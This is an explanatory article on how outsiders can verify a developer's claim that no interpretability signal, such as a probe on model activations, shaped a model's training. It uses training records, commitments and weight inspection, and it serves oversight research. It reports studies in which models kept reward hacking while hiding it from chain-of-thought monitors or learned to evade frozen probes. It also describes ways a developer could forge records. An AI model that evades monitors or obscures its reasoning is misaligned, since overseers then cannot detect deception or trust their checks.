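# Verifying how a model was trained: training records versus inspection of the weights

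## The claim to verify and the two kinds of evidence

Training verification is the practice of checking an AI developer's claims about how it trained a model, including the data, computing power and methods it used. A developer may claim, for example, that it used no interpretability signal in training, meaning no score computed from the model's internal activations or weights. Developers and auditors use such scores to check finished models for problems like deception, and if training has optimized a score, that score may no longer be reliable for these checks. Someone can test the developer's claim by examining the training records or the final weights.

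### A training step

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what the function does. Training adjusts them in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch, a small set of examples with known answers, and runs the model on it. It then computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs stray from the known answers. Next comes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The program moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and takes the next batch. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the update in essentially this form:

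wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/b) · Σᵢ ∂L(xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂w

Here wₜ is the weights at step t, b is the number of examples in the batch, L is the loss on one example with input xᵢ and answer yᵢ, and η is the step size.

A toy model with a single weight, w, shows the arithmetic. Its output is w times the input, w starts at 1, and the batch holds two examples: input 1 with answer 3, and input 2 with answer 4. The outputs are 1 and 2, so each misses by 2, and the loss, which is the average squared error, is 4. The gradients for the two examples are −4 and −8, which average to −6. With η at 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.6 and the loss drops to 1.3.

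A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints throughout a run (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). This helps with verification because someone else can take two neighbouring checkpoints, the batches used between them, and the code and settings, then repeat that stretch of training and compare the result with the second checkpoint.

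Many tasks have no single correct answer to put in the batch. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, a program or another model scores it, and the score, called the reward, replaces the labelled answer. The update makes outputs with a high reward more likely, so the reward acts as a loss with its sign reversed. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a typical setup in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They gave an agent a small codebase in which some unit tests (short automatic checks on a program) were failing, and rewarded it if it made all of them pass. A reward is whatever number the developer's scoring program returns, and that program can include a reading from inside the model. An interpretability signal can also enter the loss directly, with rather different effects on the weights.

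### What a probe reads

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one concept from that list. Anthropic, for example, built simple linear probes that sort prompts into "safe" and "dangerous", where dangerous prompts are those that trigger bad behaviour in a deliberately compromised model. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

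A linear probe computes score = ⟨z, v⟩ + b, where z is the activations, v is a fixed direction and b is a constant (not the batch size b above). One common way to find v is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which scales to v = (0.6, 0.8). Setting b to −2.3 puts the zero point halfway between the groups, so the average harmful request scores 2.5 and the average harmless one scores −2.5. A new request with activations (3, 3) scores 1.9, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

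### Why the history of the probe matters

Suppose the developer adds that score to the loss, so that training lowers it on harmful requests, hoping to get a model that does less harm. But training can also lower the score by moving the average for harmful requests from (4, 3) to (−3, 2). The probe then gives harmful requests −2.5, the same score as harmless ones, although the two groups are as far apart as before and the rest of the network can still distinguish them. The original probe, fitted before this training, can no longer separate the groups. A refitted probe, fitted anew on the trained model, would easily find the new direction.

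This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize for it. In the best-known demonstration in language models, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers lowered an agent's reward whenever a monitoring model found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The agent cheated less than an agent without the penalty but still cheated often, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

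The parallel with probes is imperfect. A chain of thought is text that the model produces, so a score for it is not an interpretability signal in the sense used here. The monitor in this experiment also read only the reasoning, not the agent's actions, which made it easier to fool. The damage seems to come from putting training pressure on what is being monitored, rather than from reinforcement learning in general. OpenAI later found in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitoring.

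The results for probes are milder than the toy example suggests. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained vision and language models against readings of their internals. The original probe largely kept working when no gradient passed through its score, but got substantially worse in the reinforcement-learning runs where one did. Refitted linear probes recovered the concept in most settings. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports similar findings for refitted probes, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For harmfulness, the refitted probes reached 0.85 to 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two untrained base models.

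If a refitted probe works about equally well whether or not the developer trained against a probe, it can still help monitor the model, but its success provides little evidence of whether that training happened.

People in the field disagree about whether developers should avoid training on model internals. The usual objection is that interpretability should be kept as a held-out test set, like exam questions that a teacher keeps out of the lessons. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* calls this the strongest concern but doubts that it settles the matter. It argues that all training optimizes some stand-in for good behaviour, and that nobody has yet shown that interpretability makes a trustworthy test: "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." Critics in the comments replied that once a model has trained against its internals, a lack of bad readings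 could just mean that the readings no longer work. A verifier doesn't have to take a side, because even someone who thinks training on probes is harmless would want to know about it before relying on the same probe.

A commenter in the same discussion observed that a reward model (a network that scores another model's outputs) with a linear final layer is more or less a probe on its own last activations. Taken literally, the claim's phrase "no interpretability signal" would then rule out such reward models, which developers have used for years. So the claim has to specify which kinds of score and which models it covers before anyone can check it.

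### The developer and the verifier

The developer trained the model and makes the claim, and the verifier checks the claim. Choi and colleagues call them Prover and Verifier. How much checking the claim needs depends on what the developer might be doing.

An honest developer may want to know whether its own statement is true. Large training runs involve many teams and scoring programs, and a setting that somebody left on can accidentally send a forbidden reading into the reward. The developer can trust what its own logs record, so the main risk is that they are incomplete.

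When an honest developer has to convince an outsider, the outsider can't take the logs on trust, but the developer will cooperate. It can save extra checkpoints, fix its random settings in advance, and answer questions. Something like this happened after graders (models that score outputs for the reward) accidentally scored chains of thought in some of OpenAI's training. Redwood Research assessed the company's evidence as an outsider in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it. Confidentiality is an obstacle, since the evidence includes the developer's data and weights. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who may see everything and will keep it secret, and leave the harder case, without such a verifier, to later work.

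A developer that is hiding something will prepare its evidence to pass the check. Choi and colleagues model such a developer as a "covert adversary", a party that lies only if it believes it is very likely to get away with it. On that assumption, the verifier needs a chance of detection high enough to deter lying, rather than certainty, and this is probably the only practical aim. The assumption would fit badly if a developer had so much at stake that it would lie at almost any risk of being caught.

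At first, an honest developer and a dishonest one look alike to an outside verifier, so the verifier has to choose its tests before it knows which it is dealing with. Assuming the developer is dishonest adds considerable work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest is an audit that typically takes a few weeks and relies on API access to the model and a little private information. The highest requires continuous verification designed to detect active deception, with a full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance.

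### Records and weights as evidence

A training record is the logged data, code, settings, rewards and checkpoints from which someone could repeat a training run. Its core is the sequence of checkpoints, each paired with the batch that led to the next one. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) calls this sequence an execution trace. The claim to verify is about the training process, and the record is the only evidence that describes that process directly, but the developer wrote it.

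A developer can falsify a training record, and doing so is not hard unless the verifier has set limits in advance on what counts as an acceptable run. Choi and colleagues give the example of a developer who declares that the finished weights were the random starting point, and could then easily invent the rest of the run.

A record can also be completely accurate but omit important information. Suppose the log for one output contains a reward of 0.7 but not the program that computed it. Anyone who repeats the update with that reward will get the right weights, whether or not a probe contributed to the reward.

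Weight inspection, or internal forensics, means examining the finished model's weights and activations. The verifier does not have to rely on anyone's description of the model, provided that the developer has handed over the weights it actually deploys. But very different training histories can produce the same weights. The toy model from earlier went from 1 to 1.6 on a batch with answers 3 and 4. If the answers had been 4 and 3.5, each example would have had a gradient of −6, but the average gradient would have been the same, and so would the new weight. A verifier who sees only the 1.6 therefore cannot tell which batch produced it.

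Thudi and colleagues showed that this also holds for real networks. They studied "unlearning", where a developer claims that certain data have no influence on a model, and found that a developer could replace the batches in a training log with others that lack those data and still get nearly identical weights. They concluded that such a claim makes sense only as a statement about the algorithm someone ran. A claim to have used no interpretability signal has much the same form, since it also asserts that something was absent from the training process.

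Suliman and colleagues later found that existing forgeries were less of a practical threat than they had seemed. When they repeated training steps, the errors from these forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences that hardware produces by itself, so a careful verifier would notice them. But a verifier needs the intermediate checkpoints and batches to make that comparison, because it can't repeat a training step with the final weights alone.

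Inspection is ambiguous in another way. As Fel and colleagues explain, a training task usually has many solutions with the same loss, and these can differ in which concepts the model relies on or expresses. Suppose a verifier finds that a probe for deception works poorly on the model. Training against the probe could have caused that, but so could ordinary training that happened to produce a different internal arrangement. To judge between these explanations, the verifier needs to know how much the probe's performance varies among models trained without a probe. That requires comparison models in addition to the finished weights.

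## How an interpretability signal can reach the weights

A developer that claims "we did not train against interpretability tools" might mean only that no probe score appeared in the loss, or that nobody used such a score for any decision that shaped the model. These two claims require very different evidence, so the verifier needs to know all the ways a score can affect the weights.

### A penalty in the loss

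A developer who wants to train a concept out of a model can add a penalty to the loss. Fel and colleagues write this as

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ · ω(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and R(θ) is the task risk, which is the task's ordinary loss or negated reward. The penalty ω(θ) measures how strongly the unwanted concept shows up, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. On the narrow reading, the developer claims that λ was 0 for every interpretability signal throughout training.

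For a model that writes text, the penalty is an average over its outputs:

ω(θ) = E[C(τ)], where C(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · ρ(sₜ)

τ is one output, t counts its tokens (words or pieces of words), and sₜ is the probe's score at token t. The function ρ turns each score into a cost of zero or more, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later tokens count for less. C(τ) is then the total cost of the output, and E means the average over prompts and over the outputs that the model samples in response.

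Each output contributes its probability times its cost to this average, and the weights can affect both. The gradient of the penalty therefore has two terms:

∇ω = E[C(τ) · ∇log π(τ|x)] + E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · ρ′(sₜ) · ∇sₜ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, π(τ|x) is the probability that the model gives output τ to prompt x, and ρ′ is the slope of ρ. The logarithm appears because the program estimates the average from sampled outputs, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm.

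Suppose a model answers a prompt honestly or deceptively, with probability 0.5 each, and the probe assigns a penalty of 0 to the honest answer and 2 to the deceptive one. The average penalty is 1. Training could reduce it to 0.5 by making the deceptive answer half as likely. It could also reduce it to 0.5 by changing the activations so that the deceptive answer's penalty is only 1, which would leave the model just as deceptive.

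The term with π is the reward route. The program treats the score as a fixed number attached to an output, like any other reward, and training changes which outputs the model samples. The term with ∇sₜ is the gradient route. The program differentiates the score through the model's activations, so training changes the activations that the probe reads. Programmers call a score "detached" if they keep only the reward route. Fel and colleagues caution that a model can still learn to evade a probe whose score is detached, because each update changes the model's activations.

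*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used the gradient route. The loss for each token was max(0, 1 + s), which reached zero once the probe's score s fell to −1, and a second term kept the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. In the more successful runs, the researchers also updated the probe after every change to the model. A developer who did this would have to declare a series of probes, because the probe in the loss kept changing.

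The reward route may be easier to add to an existing system. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* estimated that adding it would take a few days at most. The essay itself predicts enough trouble that developers would want a significant gain before trying it. Either way, technical difficulty is a weak reason to believe that a developer didn't use this route.

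The probe can run on a model other than the one being trained. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a reward that comes from a hallucination probe running on a frozen copy of the model. The copy's activations depend on the text it reads and not on the current weights, so training can't backpropagate through the probe into those weights. But a claim about "the model's own activations" would not cover this use.

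A claim that mentions only probes would also be too narrow, because Fel and colleagues instead penalize how much the model's decision depends on a concept. For example, when training a model to screen résumés, the training program can remove the part of the activations that represents gender and penalize any change in the applicant's score. This penalty can be zero even if the model still represents gender and a probe can detect it perfectly.

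### Routes outside the loss

Some methods change the computation around the loss. During training, a developer can add a direction to a model's activations to steer it, or remove one to ablate a concept. The formula for the loss stays the same, but the program evaluates it on the altered activations. Goodfire also describes editing the gradient. Its example is a model that trains on maths explained in pirate-speak and should learn only the maths. Goodfire says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the style another way, but that other algorithms can separate the maths from the style.

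A probe can also shape the training data. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model trains on pairs of answers, one labelled as better, and a probe can supply the labels. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested this as a way to make models less toxic. The training uses the standard DPO loss, which doesn't include the probe's scores. Probes can be used to filter data too. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) combines interpretability tools with several training protocols, including token filtering, which leaves selected tokens out of training. Someone who saw only the filtered data would have trouble telling that a probe had selected it.

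Selection needs no change to the training. Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same loss and different random seeds. All ten have a problem that a probe-based audit should catch, but the audit misses it one time in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer who releases a model that passed can truthfully show that λ was 0 in every run, although the probe's results determined which weights the public got. A developer can also select among checkpoints of a single run, but neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that the audit will tend to miss the problem in all of them or in none.

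Selection conveys far less information than a reward. Picking one model out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whereas a reward comes with every output. Selection probably can't reorganize a model's activations as the gradient route can, but it can pick out the one model whose problems an audit happens to miss, which makes that audit poor evidence about the model.

If the developer also changes the data or settings between attempts, retraining until a model passes the audit becomes a search for data and settings that produce a pass. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that frequent iteration like this can have much the same effect as training on the evaluation.

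An interpretability signal can also reach the weights without anyone intending it. *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the same model's system card (the report published with a model), describes an automated pipeline that identified internal features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended). The pipeline also periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. If an engineer fixes a training task because of a reading of these features, that reading has influenced the weights, and the only record may be a message to a colleague.

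Finally, a model can inherit the effects of an earlier model's training. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts written by earlier Claude models. Those models had trained on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the same concern about models whose chains of thought had accidentally affected their rewards. A later model that starts from their reasoning could partly inherit the habit of obscuring it. Both examples involve chains of thought, but the effects of training on a probe could presumably spread in the same way. Reading the transcripts might not reveal these effects, since Fel and colleagues describe a model that picked up sycophancy from the overall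 pattern of its preference data and not from any single example.

| Route | What would record it | Does it appear in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient route | Training code, loss settings, the probe's own weights | Yes, as a term |
| Reward route | Code of the scoring program, with each component of the reward | Only inside the reward total |
| Steering, ablation or gradient editing | Code for the model's computation and the weight update | No separate term |
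| Preference labels from a probe | Code and output of the labelling job | No, only the labels do |
| Data filtered by a probe | Filter code, thresholds, the rejected data | No |
| Choosing a checkpoint by audit result | Audit results for every checkpoint, the release decision | No |
| Retraining until an audit is clean | A register of all runs, including abandoned ones | No |
| People adjusting settings after seeing results | Change logs, messages, lists of who could see the results | No |
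| Training on an affected model's outputs | The origin of the data, and the earlier model's training record | No |

### Wording the claim

The narrow claim covers only the top of this table. A better test is to ask whether the released weights would have been different if the interpretability scores had come out differently. But this test is too strict to serve as the claim, because it would also rule out an audit that can block a release, and there is little point in an audit that can't change anything. A workable claim can allow such audits if the developer discloses how many there were and what followed. It could read:

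> This claim covers the released model, every run and checkpoint that led to it, and every other candidate for release. An interpretability score is any number or label computed from the activations or weights of any model, including frozen copies, except the output of a reward model or classifier if the developer trained the whole network to produce it. Except for the uses listed in the annex, (1) no interpretability score entered a loss or reward, or was used to label, weight or filter training data; (2) no training program used the findings of an interpretability tool to alter activations or gradients; (3) no person or automated process used an interpretability score to choose a checkpoint, stop or repeat a run, or change data or settings; and (4) points 1 to 3 also hold for every earlier model whose outputs the developer used as training data. The annex also lists every interpretability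 audit before release, with the model audited, the date, the result and any changes that followed.

With the annex, an outsider can tell whether a developer audited one model and released it or audited ten and released the one that passed. For a similar reason, scientists report how many comparisons they ran.

The exception keeps the claim from ruling out ordinary reward models, which can resemble probes. Developers usually train an entire reward model to produce its score, while a probe reads a network trained for another purpose. If a developer froze a language model and trained only a new final layer, the result would count as a probe under this wording, even if the developer called it a reward model.

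Point 3 will be the hardest to verify, because an engineer who has seen a bad audit result may not know whether it influenced a later choice. A developer can make the point more believable by keeping audit results away from the people who choose the data and settings.

### What developers say they exclude

One of the more detailed statements is in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, which says that the company does not train against "any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring", with two exceptions. Some transcripts from earlier models had passed through filters that could read the chain of thought, and a technical error gave reward code access to it in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Both exceptions concern chains of thought, so the report lists none for activations. Counting the filters as an exception suggests that Anthropic uses "train against" to cover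 data filtering as well as the loss and the reward.

In the report, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors and audits can influence training indirectly, because it sometimes acts on what they find. It describes a procedure to limit this influence. When an audit reveals a problem, staff build a simple, separate evaluation that reproduces it and test their fixes on that evaluation. They take the training data for the fix from a third source. They do not train or iterate against the outer layer of monitoring and audits, which serves as a held-out test. This answers much of point 3, though a verifier would still have to ask how Anthropic chose among checkpoints.

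The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less satisfied with how Anthropic's August 2026 report handles the issue. He thinks Goodhart's law also works in subtler ways than direct training, because people who know what they will measure are likely to manage it.

A developer's sincere statement about its training can also be wrong. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not directly reward models for making their reasoning look a particular way. Two months later, it disclosed that the error with the reward code had affected Opus 4.6 too. Outsiders can also be mistaken. Redwood Research noted how readily OpenAI's models write down their intent to misbehave, and praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its chains of thought free of training pressure, but graders had accidentally scored chains of thought in some of OpenAI's training.

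### When the developer uses internals on purpose

Some researchers want developers to train on model internals. A developer who does this can't claim to have used no interpretability signals in training. The claim to verify is then that the developer used them only in the ways declared in the annex.

Models with the same loss can rely on different concepts, so Fel and colleagues at Goodfire want training to specify the concepts as well as the outputs. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the screening model's score depends on it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* adds that training on outputs rewards answers that look aligned, which a capable model may learn to produce without adopting the intended behaviour. The paper presents its results as evidence against the view that developers should never train on interpretability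 signals.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models, but defends research into other versions. Its example is the human brain, where believing that a distant friend is suffering seems to be enough to affect a person's internal reward.

The dispute is largely about whether interpretability tools still work after being used in training. Refitting a probe during training may be both the most effective method and the riskiest. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* favours the research but warns that refitting could leave a model whose concepts no probe can easily read. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models quickly learned to evade frozen probes, while updated probes did change their behaviour. Newly fitted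 probes still worked on those models, which is reassuring, but the largest model had only 14 billion parameters and the experiments covered only harmfulness and honesty.

The essay's author was less concerned about the reward route than about the gradient route. One commenter expected the reward route to be worse, because a model that learns to avoid one probe through rewards might avoid other probes too. Fel and colleagues' finding that the original probe held up better without a gradient supports the author's view, but it doesn't settle what happens to other probes.

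A verifier can check a declared use only if the annex is specific. It should identify each probe, the model and layer it read, the runs that used it, whether a gradient passed through its score, and how often the developer refitted it. Declared uses also make undeclared ones harder to spot, because the verifier has to match every probe call in the training logs to an entry in the annex. If the developer had declared "none", any such call would mean something was wrong.

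Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another, to preserve an independent check. The developer would then also have to name the test tools and show that none of their scores reached the weights by any of the routes in the table.

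## Keeping a training record that covers the reward

To show that no undeclared score influenced the weights, a developer needs a record in which any such score would leave a trace. Such a record usually starts with the information needed to repeat the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, calls this information a training transcript. It consists of the metadata (settings, random seed and loss function), the batches of data in order, and the checkpoints saved during the run.

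A basic training record is enough when the data existed before the run. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own outputs, which a grader scores, so the record also has to show where each output and reward came from.

### What to save

| Item | What the developer saves | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The seed that generated them, or the earlier model and its own record | Probe training inherited from an earlier model |
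| Data and their order | Every batch, the source of each example, filtering and labelling code, rejected examples | Probe-based filters and preference labels, outputs of an affected model |
| Random seeds | Seeds for data order and for sampling outputs | Nothing directly, but a replay needs them |
| Code and container hashes | Fingerprints of the programs and of the packaged software they ran in | The gradient route, steering, ablation, gradient editing |
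| Optimizer state | The running averages that the optimizer carries between steps | Updates that don't follow from the declared code |
| Checkpoints | All of them, with times | Undeclared training between two checkpoints, the choice of one to release |
| Sampled outputs | The prompt, the full text, the checkpoint that wrote it, discarded outputs | Selection of outputs by a probe |
| Rewards | Each component, the grader's version, the exact input it received | The reward route |
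| Calls to probe services | Time, caller, model and layer, text, score | Any route that uses a shared probe, including one on a frozen copy |
| Audit results and decisions | Who saw which result, when, and what they then changed | Retraining until an audit is clean, adjusted settings |

Shavit mentions the optimizer state only in a footnote, but a replay can fail without it. Many optimizers mix earlier gradients into each new one. In the toy model from the first section, repeating the batch at w = 1.6 gives a gradient of −3, so a plain step with η = 0.1 moves the weight to 1.9. An optimizer that adds 0.9 times the previous gradient, −6, would use −8.4 and move the weight to 2.44. A verifier with only the checkpoint and the batch wouldn't know which value to expect.

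A code hash identifies the code that engineers saved, but they may have run it with further, unsaved changes. *FSPO* (2026), which documents reinforcement-learning runs, includes a "dirty flag" for such changes in its checklist, along with a digest of the configuration, a receipt from the evaluator and a log of executed actions.

The developer should save the text that the reward grader received, not just the template for building it. When reward code at Anthropic accidentally had access to chains of thought, a description of the intended input would not have revealed the error.

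Checkpoints take up most of the storage, and Shavit estimates that each may require terabytes. The rewards, grader inputs and call logs are text and numbers, so a developer who can't afford to keep every checkpoint can probably still keep all of those.

### The original record

Different batches can produce the same weights, as in the toy model, so more than one record can fit a run. A verifier who wants to know what happened needs the original record.

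Shavit's definition of a proof-of-training-transcript makes this requirement precise. It is a pair of procedures, one that the developer follows while training and reporting, and one that the verifier follows while checking. The pair has to meet these conditions:

- The verifier accepts the true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- The check takes at most J computing time.
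- No forging method that takes less than F computing time produces a false transcript that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂.

A transcript is false if its data or settings differ substantially from the original's, with differences in data counted as insertions and deletions. The last condition allows some forgeries to pass, because it only requires that a forgery that costs less than F fails with probability at least δ₂. This is enough if a good chance of detection would deter the developer.

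Proof-of-learning, an older idea in which a verifier re-runs selected steps from a training log, was meant for disputes about who owns a model. In those disputes, the forger is a thief who has the final weights but not their history. Shavit considers a forger who is the developer, knows the true history, and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to hide it. Shavit leaves the design of a provably secure scheme as an open problem.

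According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a declared run must be faithful, meaning that running it gives the claimed result, and unique, meaning that doing the declared run is the only practical way to produce a faithful declaration. Two different batches take the toy model's weight to 1.6, so declaring either one is faithful but not unique. The report's view of the forger's computing budget is more optimistic than Shavit's, because a verifier who accounts for the developer's computing power may be able to limit that budget to what the declared run uses.

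Rules about what counts as an acceptable run also help. A developer could present pieces of different runs as one run, or report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. To prevent the second, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed, so that a verifier can regenerate the weights and compare. For a run that starts from an existing model, the verifier would need that model's training record instead.

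### Committing to a record

A commitment fixes the content of a record without revealing it. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A Merkle tree lets a developer prove something about one entry without revealing the whole record, which a single hash of the record would not allow. The developer hashes each entry separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until one number, the root, is left. Suppose a record has four entries, one for each training step, and the developer combines two hashes by adding 3 times the left one to 5 times the right one and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97.

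1. The developer hashes the four entries and gets 12, 7, 31 and 5.
2. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 5 × 7 = 71. The second gives 3 × 31 + 5 × 5 = 118, which leaves 21.
3. These two give 3 × 71 + 5 × 21 = 318, which leaves 27. The developer publishes the root, 27.
4. Months later, the verifier asks for entry 3. The developer hands it over with two hashes, 5 for its neighbour and 71 for the other pair.
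5. The verifier hashes entry 3 and gets 31, combines it with 5 to get 21, and combines 71 with that to get 27, which matches the published root.

If the developer had meanwhile changed the reward in entry 3, its hash might be 40. The verifier would then get 48 and finally 65, and would know that this isn't the entry from the original tree. A real hash function is much harder to cheat than this toy rule. Even with a million entries, opening one takes only about 20 extra hashes.

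In Shavit's proposal, the verifier at first receives only hashes. The developer later supplies the actual data and checkpoints to a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The verifier gets the results of the checks but not the data.

A Merkle tree can prove that an entry was in the record, but not that the record is complete, which makes it hard to verify a claim that something never happened. Finding no probe calls in a few opened entries is little evidence that the others contain none. The verifier therefore needs the full log of calls, or at least numbered entries in a fixed format, so that a missing entry would leave a gap.

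### Committing during the run

A developer can build a Merkle tree after training, but by then it knows the final weights, the audit results and perhaps what the verifier suspects. It can look for a substitute record that fits what it knows, much as Thudi and colleagues substituted batches. Shavit therefore suggests committing to the settings and batches before training starts, when nobody can know which weights will result. The developer also has to commit without knowing how the verifier will test the record, which the verifier can ensure by keeping some of its tests secret.

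Early commitments also help prevent a developer from training repeatedly and presenting only the run that passes an audit. If the developer publishes a commitment at the start of every run, ten runs leave ten commitments, and it can't later present the tenth run as the only one.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a design in which the developer posts a full specification of a run to a tamper-evident ledger before it starts. During the run, the developer divides the steps into short segments and saves the weights, optimizer state and batch order for each. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), it combines these into a Merkle tree and posts the root. A random number generated after the root is posted then determines which segments the verifier will re-run. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which cut peak checkpoint storage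 by a factor of 5 to 17. However, a verifier who becomes suspicious a year later can't check the deleted segments.

They tested the design on small networks of up to about 500,000 weights and did not implement the ledger commitments. With ten segments per run, SciCheck rejected every run in which half of the steps were fabricated, but accepted 31% to 47% of runs in which a tenth of the steps were fabricated. If a developer tampered with one segment, the chance that the draw included it would be only 1.5% to 12%. As described, the protocol also doesn't require the segments to join up and end at the submitted model, so a developer could commit to one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing the hashes at the ends of neighbouring segments would close this gap.

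For the claim about interpretability signals, it matters more that SciCheck doesn't check how the developer arrived at the specification. The developer can experiment freely before posting it, and so could use probe-based audits to choose the settings and still pass. A record for this claim would have to start earlier and include those experiments.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that commits more often, with a signed entry at every update. Each entry contains a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. It also builds on the previous entry, so removing one breaks the chain. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system also fixes the compiled program that performs the update, so a probe term in the loss would have to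 appear in that program. A reward would probably enter as part of the data instead, so the chain would contain the number but not its source. The experiments covered pretraining, not reinforcement learning.

An entry in the training record can be false even if it was hashed and committed on time. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, kept a hash chain for small reinforcement-learning agents and could replay their recorded actions exactly, but stresses that this can't establish that the recorder was honest. A developer who plans ahead can commit to a false entry on schedule, but must then keep it consistent with everything that follows, without knowing which entries the verifier will open.

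### Data that do not exist yet

Shavit noted that committing to the batches in advance doesn't obviously extend to online reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model produces them. The developer can still commit in advance to what generates the data, including the prompts and their order, the sampling code and seeds, and the graders. It can then commit to each group of outputs and rewards before making the update that uses them. A verifier would still need to check that the outputs came from the model as it was at that step.

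Distributed training projects have had to solve this problem because they use outputs from strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Each contributor compares the hash of the checkpoint it downloads with the published hash. A formula based on the contributor's address and the step number determines which prompts it gets, so it can't pick easy ones. While generating an answer, the contributor also commits to the model's final-layer activations every 32 tokens. A validator later runs the finished text through the model and checks the resulting activations against those commitments. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and producing the commitments slows contributors by about 1%.

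The commitment scheme comes from *TOPLOC* (2025). In that paper's tests, it detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check that stores four bytes per token and can reject outputs from an outdated or modified checkpoint.

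These checks protect a trainer from its contributors, and in INTELLECT-2 the project ran the updates on central machines it trusted. To check a developer, an outside verifier would have to run the checks, using checkpoints the developer had already committed to. Even then, a valid proof wouldn't show that the developer kept the first answer the model gave. The developer could sample twenty answers, keep the one with the best probe score, and supply a valid proof for that one. Fixing the sampling seeds in advance would make this harder, as would requiring the developer to commit to discarded answers.

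Such checks would themselves have to be listed in the annex as a data filter under the wording in the previous section, because they compute numbers from activations and use them to reject outputs.

### The grader behind the reward

INTELLECT-2 verifies outputs much more thoroughly than rewards, which only have to fall within preset bounds. Its graders were maths checkers and unit tests, which left little room to hide anything. A more complex grader could hide a probe even if every number in the log were correct.

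Suppose the logged reward of 0.7 from the first section was 0.9 from unit tests minus a 0.2 penalty for a probe score. The developer can commit to the 0.7 on time, and the Merkle tree will pass verification. Even Shavit's definition might not count this record as false, since the data, settings and checkpoints are all genuine.

According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers who release a research agent typically include the model and its training data, but no reward specification that someone else could run.

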